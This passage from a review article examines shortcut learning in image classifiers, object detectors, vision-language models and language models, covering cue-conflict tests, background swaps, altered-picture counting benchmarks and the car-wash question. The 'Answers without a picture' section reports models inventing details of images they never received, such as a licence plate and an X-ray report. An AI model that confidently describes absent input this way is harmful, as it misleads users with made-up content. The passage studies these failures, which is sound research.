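Several parts of the original claim still hold. When shape and texture conflicted and the networks' answers matched one of them, they usually matched the texture. People's answers did not, and changing the training data reversed the networks' bias. When texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost only 2%, though the network also lost more than people under every other change. The 2025 results undermine the stronger interpretation, that networks recognise ordinary photographs mostly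 by surface texture. They are also evidence against a texture bias built into convolutional networks, but Geirhos and colleagues had not claimed this and attributed the bias to ImageNet.

The most important cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied more on texture than networks of the same design trained on everyday photographs, while those trained on medical pictures relied more on colour.

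### Newer tests of shape and texture

Many of the original cue-conflict pictures are hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in pictures from the original set and from a new one. For the original set, agreement between people was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from their full list of labels, they named the shape in 4% of the original pictures and the texture in 21%. The shape share doesn't show how low these numbers are, because it only compares shape answers with texture answers. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape share of 80%, the same as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

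The new set has 6,000 pictures, each showing a single cue. Some show the shape of an object with a distinctive outline, such as an hourglass, and others show the texture of an object with a distinctive surface, such as a strawberry. A network that ranks the correct label in place *r* scores 1/*r*, and the researchers average these scores separately for shape and texture. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that the network has no strong texture preference. But Kim and colleagues chose categories and pictures in which networks could recognise both cues, which probably helped to produce an even result.

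Models trained on much larger collections come closer to matching people, and CLIP nearly did in Burgert's experiment. Kim and colleagues found a shape preference in versions of CLIP and in DINOv2, a family of models trained on 142 million pictures. Most of the CLIP versions showed no clear preference on the old cue-conflict pictures, so the choice of test can still change the conclusion.

The old result keeps reappearing in networks with more conventional training. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks mostly followed texture on a small cue-conflict set, while language-guided training shifted them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that generative models, which learn what pictures look like as well as how to label them, also favoured shape more than conventional networks did. Researchers now interpret such shifts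 more carefully. *The Shape of Events* (2026) cites the 2025 criticism and describes its own result as a change in preference rather than reduced reliance on texture.

### Changing the background

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports how a commercial labelling service classified pictures of cows in different settings. The service was 99% confident that a picture from an alpine pasture showed a cow. For one picture of a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "Water" and "Beach" but no animal.

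For a larger test, Beery and colleagues used unaltered photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each site hardly changes, and each site has its own mix of species, so the scenery partly predicts the animal. They trained a network on ten sites in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from those sites and 41.04% of pictures from nine other sites in the same region. The network needed about 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at the new sites as it reached with 500 at the original ones.

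Cropping the pictures tightly around the animals removed most of the background and sharply cut the error rates, to 8.14% at the original sites and 19.56% at the new ones. Errors were still more than twice as common at the new sites. The background left inside the crop may explain part of this gap, as may differences in lighting, viewing angle and type of camera, which cropping can't remove.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by editing pictures. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one set, each new background came from another picture of the same category, and in a second set, it came from a random category. Both sets contain the same editing flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect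 of the background's category. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on the second set for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the nine categories. The researchers could not explain why the gap was smaller for the first group. Neither finer categories nor more pictures reduced the gap by much.

Backgrounds contain a lot of information about the label. Networks trained on pictures with the objects removed classified 40–50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. More accurate networks tended to classify more pictures correctly from the background alone, but misleading backgrounds reduced their accuracy less, so a network can learn to use backgrounds without learning less about objects.

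For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network label the picture with the background's category instead of the object's. They searched for the worst background for each object, so this figure is a poor estimate of how often ordinary backgrounds mislead a network. Training on objects with random backgrounds helped, raising accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 percentage points, but it somewhat lowered accuracy on the original pictures.

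Later networks are still less accurate when an object appears against an unusual background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 categories onto 1,137 backgrounds and tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP. They ranked each pairing by how different the pasted object was from the one originally in the scene. Every model became less accurate as this difference grew, with a drop of 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for the pasted object's size and position and for visible edges around it.

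The ranking came from the internal weights of ten trained classifiers, so "different" means different according to those weights. Rankings based on word meanings gave other patterns. The decline is also an average over backgrounds. On some backgrounds, accuracy was higher with less similar objects, and these were more often scenes with signs of people than natural landscapes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model fails more often when a scene looks stranger to a person.

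Bersch and colleagues also looked inside a vision transformer. In some of its errors, many image patches pointed to the correct object, and the right label was nearly always among the model's top five answers. A rule that sometimes replaced the top answer with the runner-up raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to choose the rule. However, in most of the extra errors with distant backgrounds, few patches pointed to the object.

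The influence of a background can also spread within a network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a network on a picture with and without a visual cue, such as the original background. They then took the internal values at the cue's location from the run without the cue and inserted them into the run with it. This undid most of the cue's effect on the answer in early layers but not in later ones, where the effect no longer depended on that location.

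### The elephant in the living room

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A leading detector missed the elephant in some positions and labelled it a chair in another. Adding the elephant also changed the results for other objects. In some versions the detector no longer found a cup and a book, and in one it changed a chair's label to "couch".

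The average effect was smaller than these examples suggest. The researchers pasted objects at many positions in 29 pictures and scored how well the boxes around the original objects matched before and after, with 1 as a perfect match. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of the positions, but in many of these the pasted object covered part of something else. When they counted only positions where it covered nothing, the figure was 4.5%.

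Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. Pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges, and a detector may never have trained on pictures with both elephants and living rooms. The second cause can't explain every error, since copying an object to another place in the same picture also led to errors. In one case, a detector labeled the foot of a copied cow as a remote control when it was near a television. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap too much, so losing one box can bring back another and set off a chain of changes.

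A detector can also label an object using pixels that belong to something else. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When the researchers also blanked out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The surroundings therefore affected the label in this picture, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

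More recent detectors have similar problems. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add objects to street scenes, then tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes. The detector repeatedly missed objects in certain parts of a scene, even when every added object was a robot and the prompt was always "object on the street". Whether it missed an object seemed to depend more on where the object was than on what kind of object it was.

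*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removes an essential part of an object from a picture. Two detectors, OWLv2 and YOLOE, could not reliably detect whether the part was missing. OWLv2 found most of the parts in the original pictures only after the researchers made it very sensitive. At that setting it could mistake one part for another, for example by labelling a bubbler hole as the missing drain hole.

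### A different picture with the same answer

Adversarial examples are usually pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network's output changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues instead changed what a picture showed while keeping the network's output the same. They call the network's failure to respond to such changes excessive invariance.

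They built an invertible network, which turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers from which one can reconstruct the picture exactly. The network uses the first 1,000 numbers, *z*<sub>s</sub>, as its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories and ignores the rest, *z*<sub>n</sub>. The researchers took the scores from picture A and the ignored numbers from picture B, then ran the network *F* backwards to make a new picture:

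*x*\* = *F*<sup>−1</sup>(*z*<sub>s</sub>(A), *z*<sub>n</sub>(B))

The new picture looked like picture B, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as picture A. The network classified ordinary pictures about as well as ResNet-18, a standard network. Its top answer was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet test pictures, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. The researchers also produced nearly the same effect in a conventional network by adjusting a picture step by step until its scores matched another picture's.

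Some invariance is unavoidable, because a network that reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture to 1,000 scores must give the same scores to many different pictures. A good classifier would give the same scores to pictures of the same thing, but in these experiments the network also gave them to pictures that people would put in different categories.

The information about the object was still there. A second classifier that used only the ignored numbers did even better than the original. Jacobsen and colleagues explain this by splitting the information that a picture *x* contains about its label *y* into two parts:

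*I*(*y*; *x*) = *I*(*y*; *z*<sub>s</sub>) + *I*(*y*; *z*<sub>n</sub> | *z*<sub>s</sub>)

The scores contain part of the information about a picture's label. The rest is whatever the ignored numbers would add beyond the scores. Training with cross-entropy increases the information in the scores. Once the scores are enough to label the training pictures, the loss does not push the network to use other evidence, even if that evidence would matter when conditions change.

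In one experiment, researchers added a single pixel to each training picture of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed which digit the picture showed. A standard network made no errors on the training pictures, but it mislabelled 73.8% of test digits when the pixel was missing, even though the digits were as clear as before. In another version, each digit had its own kind of background texture during training. The error rate reached 87.8% when the researchers paired digits and textures at random.

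Jacobsen and colleagues then changed the loss to penalise the invertible network whenever another classifier could predict the label from the ignored numbers. This reduced the network's error rate when the pixel was absent from 57.1% to 34.7%. The original loss therefore caused a good part of the problem, but changing it did not eliminate the problem.

Defending against ordinary adversarial examples can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more likely than undefended ones to keep the same answer when a small change altered the correct label.

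### Altered pictures are also unusual pictures

Classifiers may lose accuracy on edited pictures partly because the pictures are unfamiliar, and Xiao's figures show how large this effect can be. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the object was on another background from its own category, and to 76.3% when the background came from a random category. Changing the background's category accounted for only 6 points of the 20-point drop. Most of the rest came from cutting and pasting, though the original background may also have contained useful details that its replacement lacked.

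Xiao and colleagues compared two pictures with the same kind of edit, which is much more informative than comparing an edited picture with the original. The cue-conflict test has no such control. Burgert's experiment compares different kinds of edit, and some networks may have been trained more on one kind than another. For example, modern training often includes pictures with pieces blanked out, which may help a network classify pictures with shuffled squares whether or not it relies less on local shape.

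The people in these experiments also saw strange pictures and usually recognised the objects, so the difference in performance between people and networks is real even when its cause is uncertain. This difference is weaker evidence about how a network classifies ordinary photographs. The pictures made with the invertible network are an extreme case. They show that a network can give the same scores to two very different pictures, but its normal accuracy on real photographs suggests that such pairs are rare among such photographs.

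Error rates on edited pictures don't estimate how often a classifier fails in normal use, because the researchers chose how often shape and texture conflict or a background misleads. Beery's camera-trap figures come closer to estimating this, since biologists needed to label those pictures anyway. Classifiers did much worse on camera-trap pictures from unfamiliar places, but these figures can't show how much of the drop the background caused.

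## Vision-language models tested on things people see at once

The classifiers in the altered-picture experiments mostly chose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model answers questions in words, so researchers can ask it about things a person notices at once, such as which object is the odd one out or how many legs a dog has. These models can also take a new kind of shortcut by giving the usual answer, which they have learned from text.

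### From picture to answer

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder, often a version of CLIP, turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the question and produces an answer one token at a time. Developers have usually trained the language model on a great deal of text before giving it any pictures.

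A detail such as a dog's fifth leg can get lost at any of these stages. Shrinking the picture may blur the leg before the encoder receives it. The encoder may produce nearly the same numbers for four legs and five, or the projector may discard the difference. Even if the difference reaches the language model, the model may still answer "four", because dogs have four legs in almost all of its training data.

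### The odd one out

In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell what makes an object stand out. Their test, SalBench, includes 2,514 synthetic pictures, each with a 7 by 7 grid of similar items in which one differs in colour, size or orientation. It also includes 2,001 photographs of similar objects in which one stands out, and there the difference can also be in shape, pattern, focus or location.

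SalBench has three tasks. In the detection task, the model receives a picture and a list of features, and must name every feature in which one object differs from the rest. The referring task adds the odd object's coordinates to the question, and the visual referring task marks the object with a red box. None of the tasks requires the model to give the odd object's location.

For each feature, the researchers calculated an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (how often the model is right when it names the feature) and recall *R* (how many of the pictures with that feature it finds):

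F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

They then averaged over the features. The table shows results out of 100 for some of the models, all released in 2024, when the prompt included no worked examples:

| | Detection, synthetic | Detection, natural | Referring, synthetic | Referring, natural | Visual referring, synthetic | Visual referring, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 47.6 | 88.4 | 47.3 | 73.5 | 42.6 |
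| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7 | 48.2 | 90.3 | 51.1 | 87.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 88.8 | 41.6 | 93.6 | 44.6 | 74.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.7 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 57.4 | 35.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | 16.3 | 24.5 | 10.1 | 21.4 | 16.6 | 20.8 |

The best models did well on the synthetic pictures but had the most trouble with small differences. GPT-4o correctly named size as the difference in 93.3% of the pictures where the odd item had less than 0.3 times or more than 3 times the area of the others. When the ratio was between 0.5 and 1.5, its accuracy was only 36.8%, but a person may not notice some of those differences at once either. Marking the odd item with a red box lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the large size differences to 42.5%. The box is itself a conspicuous colour difference, which may have led the model to answer "colour".

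Small models sometimes did no better than they would have by always giving the same answer. Answering "orientation" for every synthetic picture gives an F1 score of about 51 for orientation and 0 for both colour and size, an average of 17. LLaVA scored slightly lower in detection, at 16.3.

The scores on photographs are harder to interpret. The paper's abstract reports GPT-4o's 47.6 as an accuracy, but it is an F1 score, so it doesn't mean the model failed on about half of the photographs. Many photographs have several correct labels, and 47% of the odd objects differ in colour and in something else. A model that reports a red apple among green ones loses points if it doesn't add that the apple is also smaller. The average also gives orientation, which applies to 8% of the photographs, as much weight as colour, which applies to 84%. GPT-4o scored around 90 for colour and between 30 and 36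 for size, depending on how many other objects were in the photograph. Even the colour score is weak evidence that the model saw the difference, since answering "colour" every time would score about 91. The scores on photographs show that the models were bad at listing all the differences, which is a much weaker finding than that they couldn't see the odd object.

Dahou and colleagues also trained four models on data that included many synthetic odd-one-out pictures. These models scored only 16 to 19 in detection, and the researchers concluded that current designs and training methods are unsuitable for such features. But those scores are close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer, so this particular training may have failed. Qwen2-VL-72B, which also connects an image encoder to a language model, scored 88.8.

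### An extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of familiar things altered to contradict common knowledge. These included a bird with three legs, a puma with five, an Adidas shoe with four stripes, flags with an extra star and chessboards with a missing piece. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which were among the leading models in spring 2025.

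All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy and gave the usual answer 75.70% of the time. Accuracy was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg. Without the optical illusions, where a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, the overall average would be about 11%.

Two explanations fit these results. The models may fail to detect the extra leg, or they may detect it but rely so heavily on what they learned in training that the leg hardly affects the answer. Perfect scores on the unaltered pictures can't settle this, because a model could learn in training how many legs a puma has and answer without counting. The usual answer on the altered pictures, "four", can't settle it either, because a model that couldn't detect the fifth leg would also give that answer. Vo and colleagues ran several further tests that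 help distinguish between these explanations.

People could easily see the extra legs. In a study with 78 participants, people who saw an altered animal for a fifth of a second counted its legs correctly half the time, and those who had two seconds were right 93.75% of the time. Tripling the width and height of the pictures raised the models' accuracy across all the subjects pictured by less than three percentage points, so low resolution wasn't their main problem either.

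Changing the question but not the picture gives cleaner evidence that models rely on expectation. When the researchers replaced neutral words such as "this puzzle" with names such as "this Sudoku puzzle", the average accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini fell by 4.75 points. On chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) boards, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 15.6%. Since only the wording changed, the name must have pushed the model towards the usual answer. Adding the name made no difference for animals, where accuracy was already close to zero.

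Other tests suggest that the models also counted badly. Removing the background from the altered pictures raised average accuracy to 38.14% and lowered the share of usual answers to 35.12%. But the share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so the models often miscounted even when they no longer gave the usual answer.

A warning had a similar effect on o4-mini. The researchers showed it one normal and one five-legged animal, both labelled, and then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. The model's strong expectation had apparently hidden an inability to count the legs. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 9.5% to 60.8% with the same example and warning, though these also make "five" a good guess.

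Moondream, a much smaller model with 2 billion parameters, did far better on the animals, scoring 74.4%. Its developers had trained it to mark the position of each item, and Vo and colleagues counted the marks. A small model whose training rewards locating things can therefore detect the extra legs. Asking the five leading models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy by less than one point.

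Expectations can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. Asked how many marks that cell contained, the models were right 22.4% of the time and gave the number that fitted the pattern 43.5% of the time. The researchers invented these grids, so the models could not have memorised the answers from the internet.

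### A missing leg

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly small numbers in a paired test, because counting mistakes are less likely when there are few things to count. Each of the 554 pairs has a normal picture and a copy in which only one count differs, for example a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The model chooses from four numbers, which always include the usual count and the one in the altered picture.

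Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although these figures come from a majority vote of 25 people per picture, which removes most individual slips. The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors on the altered pictures. If the models had chosen at random among the three wrong numbers, the usual count would have made up about a third of the errors.

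Separating the results by whether parts were added or removed gives better evidence about expectation than the average does. The models gave the usual count in 22–36% of cases when the altered picture had extra parts, and in 64–67% when parts were missing. Poor sight can explain why a model overlooks a fifth leg, but it less naturally explains why a model counts a fourth leg that isn't there.

Difficulty with counting still accounts for some of the errors. On the altered pictures, accuracy was 69% when the correct answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the normal pictures did not fall as the number rose, presumably because the models could recall the answer.

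The researchers also tried to weaken the models' expectation. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average. Accuracy rose by the same average amount when they told the models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, which suggests that recognising the parrot in the picture is enough to make the models recall the usual count.

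How often models answer from expectation rather than from the picture depends on the subject. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures was 20% for insects and other crawling creatures but 82% for buildings. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar spread for GPT-5, which answered correctly for 85.1% of the altered pictures in an industrial category but 15.1% of those that required counting. Nearly all of its counting errors matched the usual answer.

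### Answers without a picture

A model with strong expectations about pictures might do well on a visual test without seeing any. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 questions about pictures but left the pictures out. On average, the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as if they had received a picture more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and GPT-5 wrote a report describing a normal chest X-ray. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of the models.

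The researchers then withheld the pictures and videos from six widely used tests. They divided each model's accuracy without pictures by its accuracy with them:

share kept = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures

Without the pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70–80% of the scores they got with them. This measure doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, where random guessing scores 50%. If a model scores 70% with the pictures, random guessing would keep 71% of that score.

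On MicroVQA, a multiple-choice test about microscope pictures with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1 got about 44% right without pictures and 61.5% with them. Guessing alone doesn't explain the score without pictures. The model can evidently answer many questions from their wording and general knowledge, and some of the questions may have been in its training data.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without giving it the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the rule in Zech's study that ranked patients by hospital, the model did well without using anything in the X-ray. It relied on the wording of the questions.

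To make the tests depend more on the pictures, the researchers removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its picture, which left about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures then fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, but only from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. The MicroVQA score is below the 20% expected from random choice among five options, and it probably understates how well GPT-5.1 uses pictures. The filter also removes easy questions and lucky guesses, and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

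These results don't show that a model ignores a picture it has received, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they do. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the picture, but treats the comparison only as indirect evidence of whether the model used the picture. The answers may match even if the model used it, because the picture may show what the question suggests. Altered pictures avoid this problem because the picture and the model's expectation lead to different answers.

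### Which failures have shrunk

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, were both tested on several of these tasks. The first five rows below come from Vo and colleagues. The last comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, which describes a test in which OpenAI removed the charts from questions about scientific charts.

| | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered chess and xiangqi boards, correct | 42.7% | 84.7% |
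| Altered flags, correct | 5.0% | 25.8% |
| Altered logos, correct | 7.6% | 15.0% |
| Animals with an extra leg, correct | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Optical illusions, correct | 50.4% | 48.5% |
| Confident answers about missing charts | 86.7% | 9% |

Counting improved most on board games, where a model can check a position piece by piece. Models that reason before answering had already done better than the others on these. GPT-5 still failed on almost every animal with an extra leg. Grok-4, another newer model, averaged 17.7% over all of Vo's subjects, about the same as the older models.

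The improvement on missing charts may not extend to other missing pictures. GPT-5 was among the models that often described absent pictures in tests Asadi and colleagues published in March 2026. Those tests used different questions and reached the models through the developer interface. The researchers found that the chat versions noticed a missing picture more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question largely removed this advantage.

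Newer models may depend less on the text of visual tests. The counts that Asadi and colleagues give for three of their tests imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 71–75% of its accuracy without pictures, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, kept 47–55%. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro kept less than half, which conflicts with the paper's statement that every model kept more than half on every test.

Larger models have not consistently done better on altered pictures. In Vo's tests, the larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones. In *CounterCount*, larger models were more accurate in every open family except Gemma 3.

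The newest models tested on altered pictures are Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, released in June and July 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of the sixteen models in *CounterCount* on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for these tests, so Claude Sonnet 5 might do better in normal use. When they turned it on for four open models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points.

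## Language models tested on simple questions

A vision-language model that counts four legs on a five-legged puma is relying on what pumas usually look like. Text-only models make similar mistakes, and researchers had found shortcuts in text well before today's chatbots. The early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither.

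Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple classifier only the second sentence of each pair. It did far better than chance at judging whether that sentence followed from the first, which it had not seen. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues in them. For example, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never" when they had to write a contradiction. A model could therefore score well using these clues alone, although one that received both sentences might still have compared them.

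*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models that were given two sentences and asked whether the second follows from the first. In ordinary training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually does follow. The paper's test set, HANS, includes pairs in which it doesn't. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. Models that did well on the standard test, including BERT, a leading model at the time, nearly always answered that the second sentence in such pairs followed. HANS is a cue-conflict test in which word overlap is the shortcut and sentence structure is the core feature.

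BERT learned this task from one dataset, so researchers could look for the shortcut there. Current language models learn from a vast range of text, which makes it much harder to tell where a particular behavior comes from.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four, listed by Jo (2026) in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, recommended walking. He needed to drive, because the car had to get to the car wash too. The question left that condition unstated, and distance is a good guide for most trips.

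Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the car wash question to 53 models for Opper, a company that provides access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 chose "drive". Over ten attempts, 33 models were never right, 15 were right some of the time, and five were right every time. Those five were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and much older model. GPT-5.2 was wrong all ten times.

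Some right answers came with bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single attempt, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten later attempts but concluded that the user should walk.

Opper also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the models did better. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, but ten attempts are too few to distinguish it from the human average. The condition is obvious in that most people infer it, but more than a quarter did not choose the answer that follows from it. Respondents only had to press one of two buttons, and some may have answered without much thought.

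Others may have understood the question differently. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people blamed the question for leaving out information. Marina Danilevsky, an IBM researcher, argues in the article that such challenges test whether a model can work out what the user wants. One could even argue that a helpful reader should assume the car is already at the car wash, since someone who had to bring it would hardly ask whether to walk. On that assumption, it would make sense for Claude Opus 4.5 to advise, as it did in one of Wunderlich's runs, walking there and then driving the car through the wash.

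Jo's experiment suggests that missing information about the car's location explains only part of the failure. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the question alone, with the distance changed to 100 metres, it wrongly recommended walking in all 20 trials. When Jo added a description of the user that said she was at home and her car was parked in the driveway, the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials.

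### Moving the car wash further away

One question can't show how a model weighs distance against the unstated condition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps. They used seven models with public weights, which allowed them to read off the probability of each answer directly. For every distance *d* they calculated a score:

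*s*(*d*) = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

The score is positive when the model prefers walking to driving. A score of 4.9 means "walk" is about 134 times as probable as "drive". The researchers made one curve of scores for the car wash and another for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

Suppose that the condition governs the answer. A model that registers that the car must come along should prefer driving at 10 metres as firmly as at 10 kilometres, so its car-wash curve should be flat and below zero. Now suppose instead that the condition is only one influence among others. The car-wash curve should then have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but sit lower by some amount δ:

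*s*<sub>car wash</sub>(*d*) ≈ *s*<sub>coffee</sub>(*d*) + δ, with δ below zero

In the second case the model's answer depends on whether δ is large enough to outweigh the preference for walking at that distance.

All seven models fitted the second description better. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, and no car-wash curve was flat. The table shows four of the models:

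| | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Score at 10 m, car wash | Average shift | Starts to prefer driving, coffee shop | Starts to prefer driving, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | Not within 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B still preferred walking to driving when the car wash was one kilometre away. The need to bring the car affected its score, but too little to change the answer at short distances. This matches the crude scoring rule for waterbirds, in which a model can give the bird some weight and still classify the image by its background.

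GPT-OSS-120B correctly favoured driving at every distance because its bias towards walking was weak, even for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its car-wash curve still fell with distance like the others, so a test of accuracy alone would overstate its grasp of the problem. It did badly on other questions of the same kind in later tests, and it answered Wunderlich's version of the car-wash question correctly only once in ten attempts.

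Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, but this is less accurate for some models. Correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together but doesn't measure whether the gap between them changes. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres, compared with an average of 4.9. There is strong evidence that distance keeps its influence when the condition applies, but weaker evidence that the condition adds a fixed amount.

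A shift can also be large enough that a model answers correctly every time. In a similar test, the researchers varied the price of a cheaper business that could not provide the service the user needed. Five of six models chose the suitable business at every price, although the price still affected their scores.

One limitation is that the researchers read off the probabilities before the models wrote anything, so the scores reflect initial answers that written reasoning might correct. The lack of written reasoning may explain why GPT-OSS-20B assigned a higher probability to walking even when the coffee shop was 100 kilometres away.

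### Which conditions models miss

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues built HOB, the Heuristic Override Benchmark. It contains 500 prompts, and in 142 of them an unstated condition rules out the tempting answer. Fourteen models answered these 142 correctly 84.2% of the time on average, but accuracy depended heavily on the kind of condition:

| Kind of condition | Example | Average accuracy |
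|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | One person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | Nobody should drive on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Twelve of the 14 models did worst on presence questions. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4% of them right and GPT-OSS-120B got 31.7%. GPT-OSS-120B's low score supports the view that its success in the distance test had little to do with the condition.

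Conditions of presence may be difficult partly because of the cues that accompany them. HOB combines these conditions only with cues about distance or speed, and questions with a distance cue were the hardest overall, at 74.0% accuracy. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy also fell as the cue got stronger, from 84.3% with a weak cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 70.0% with a strong one.

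### Taking the condition away

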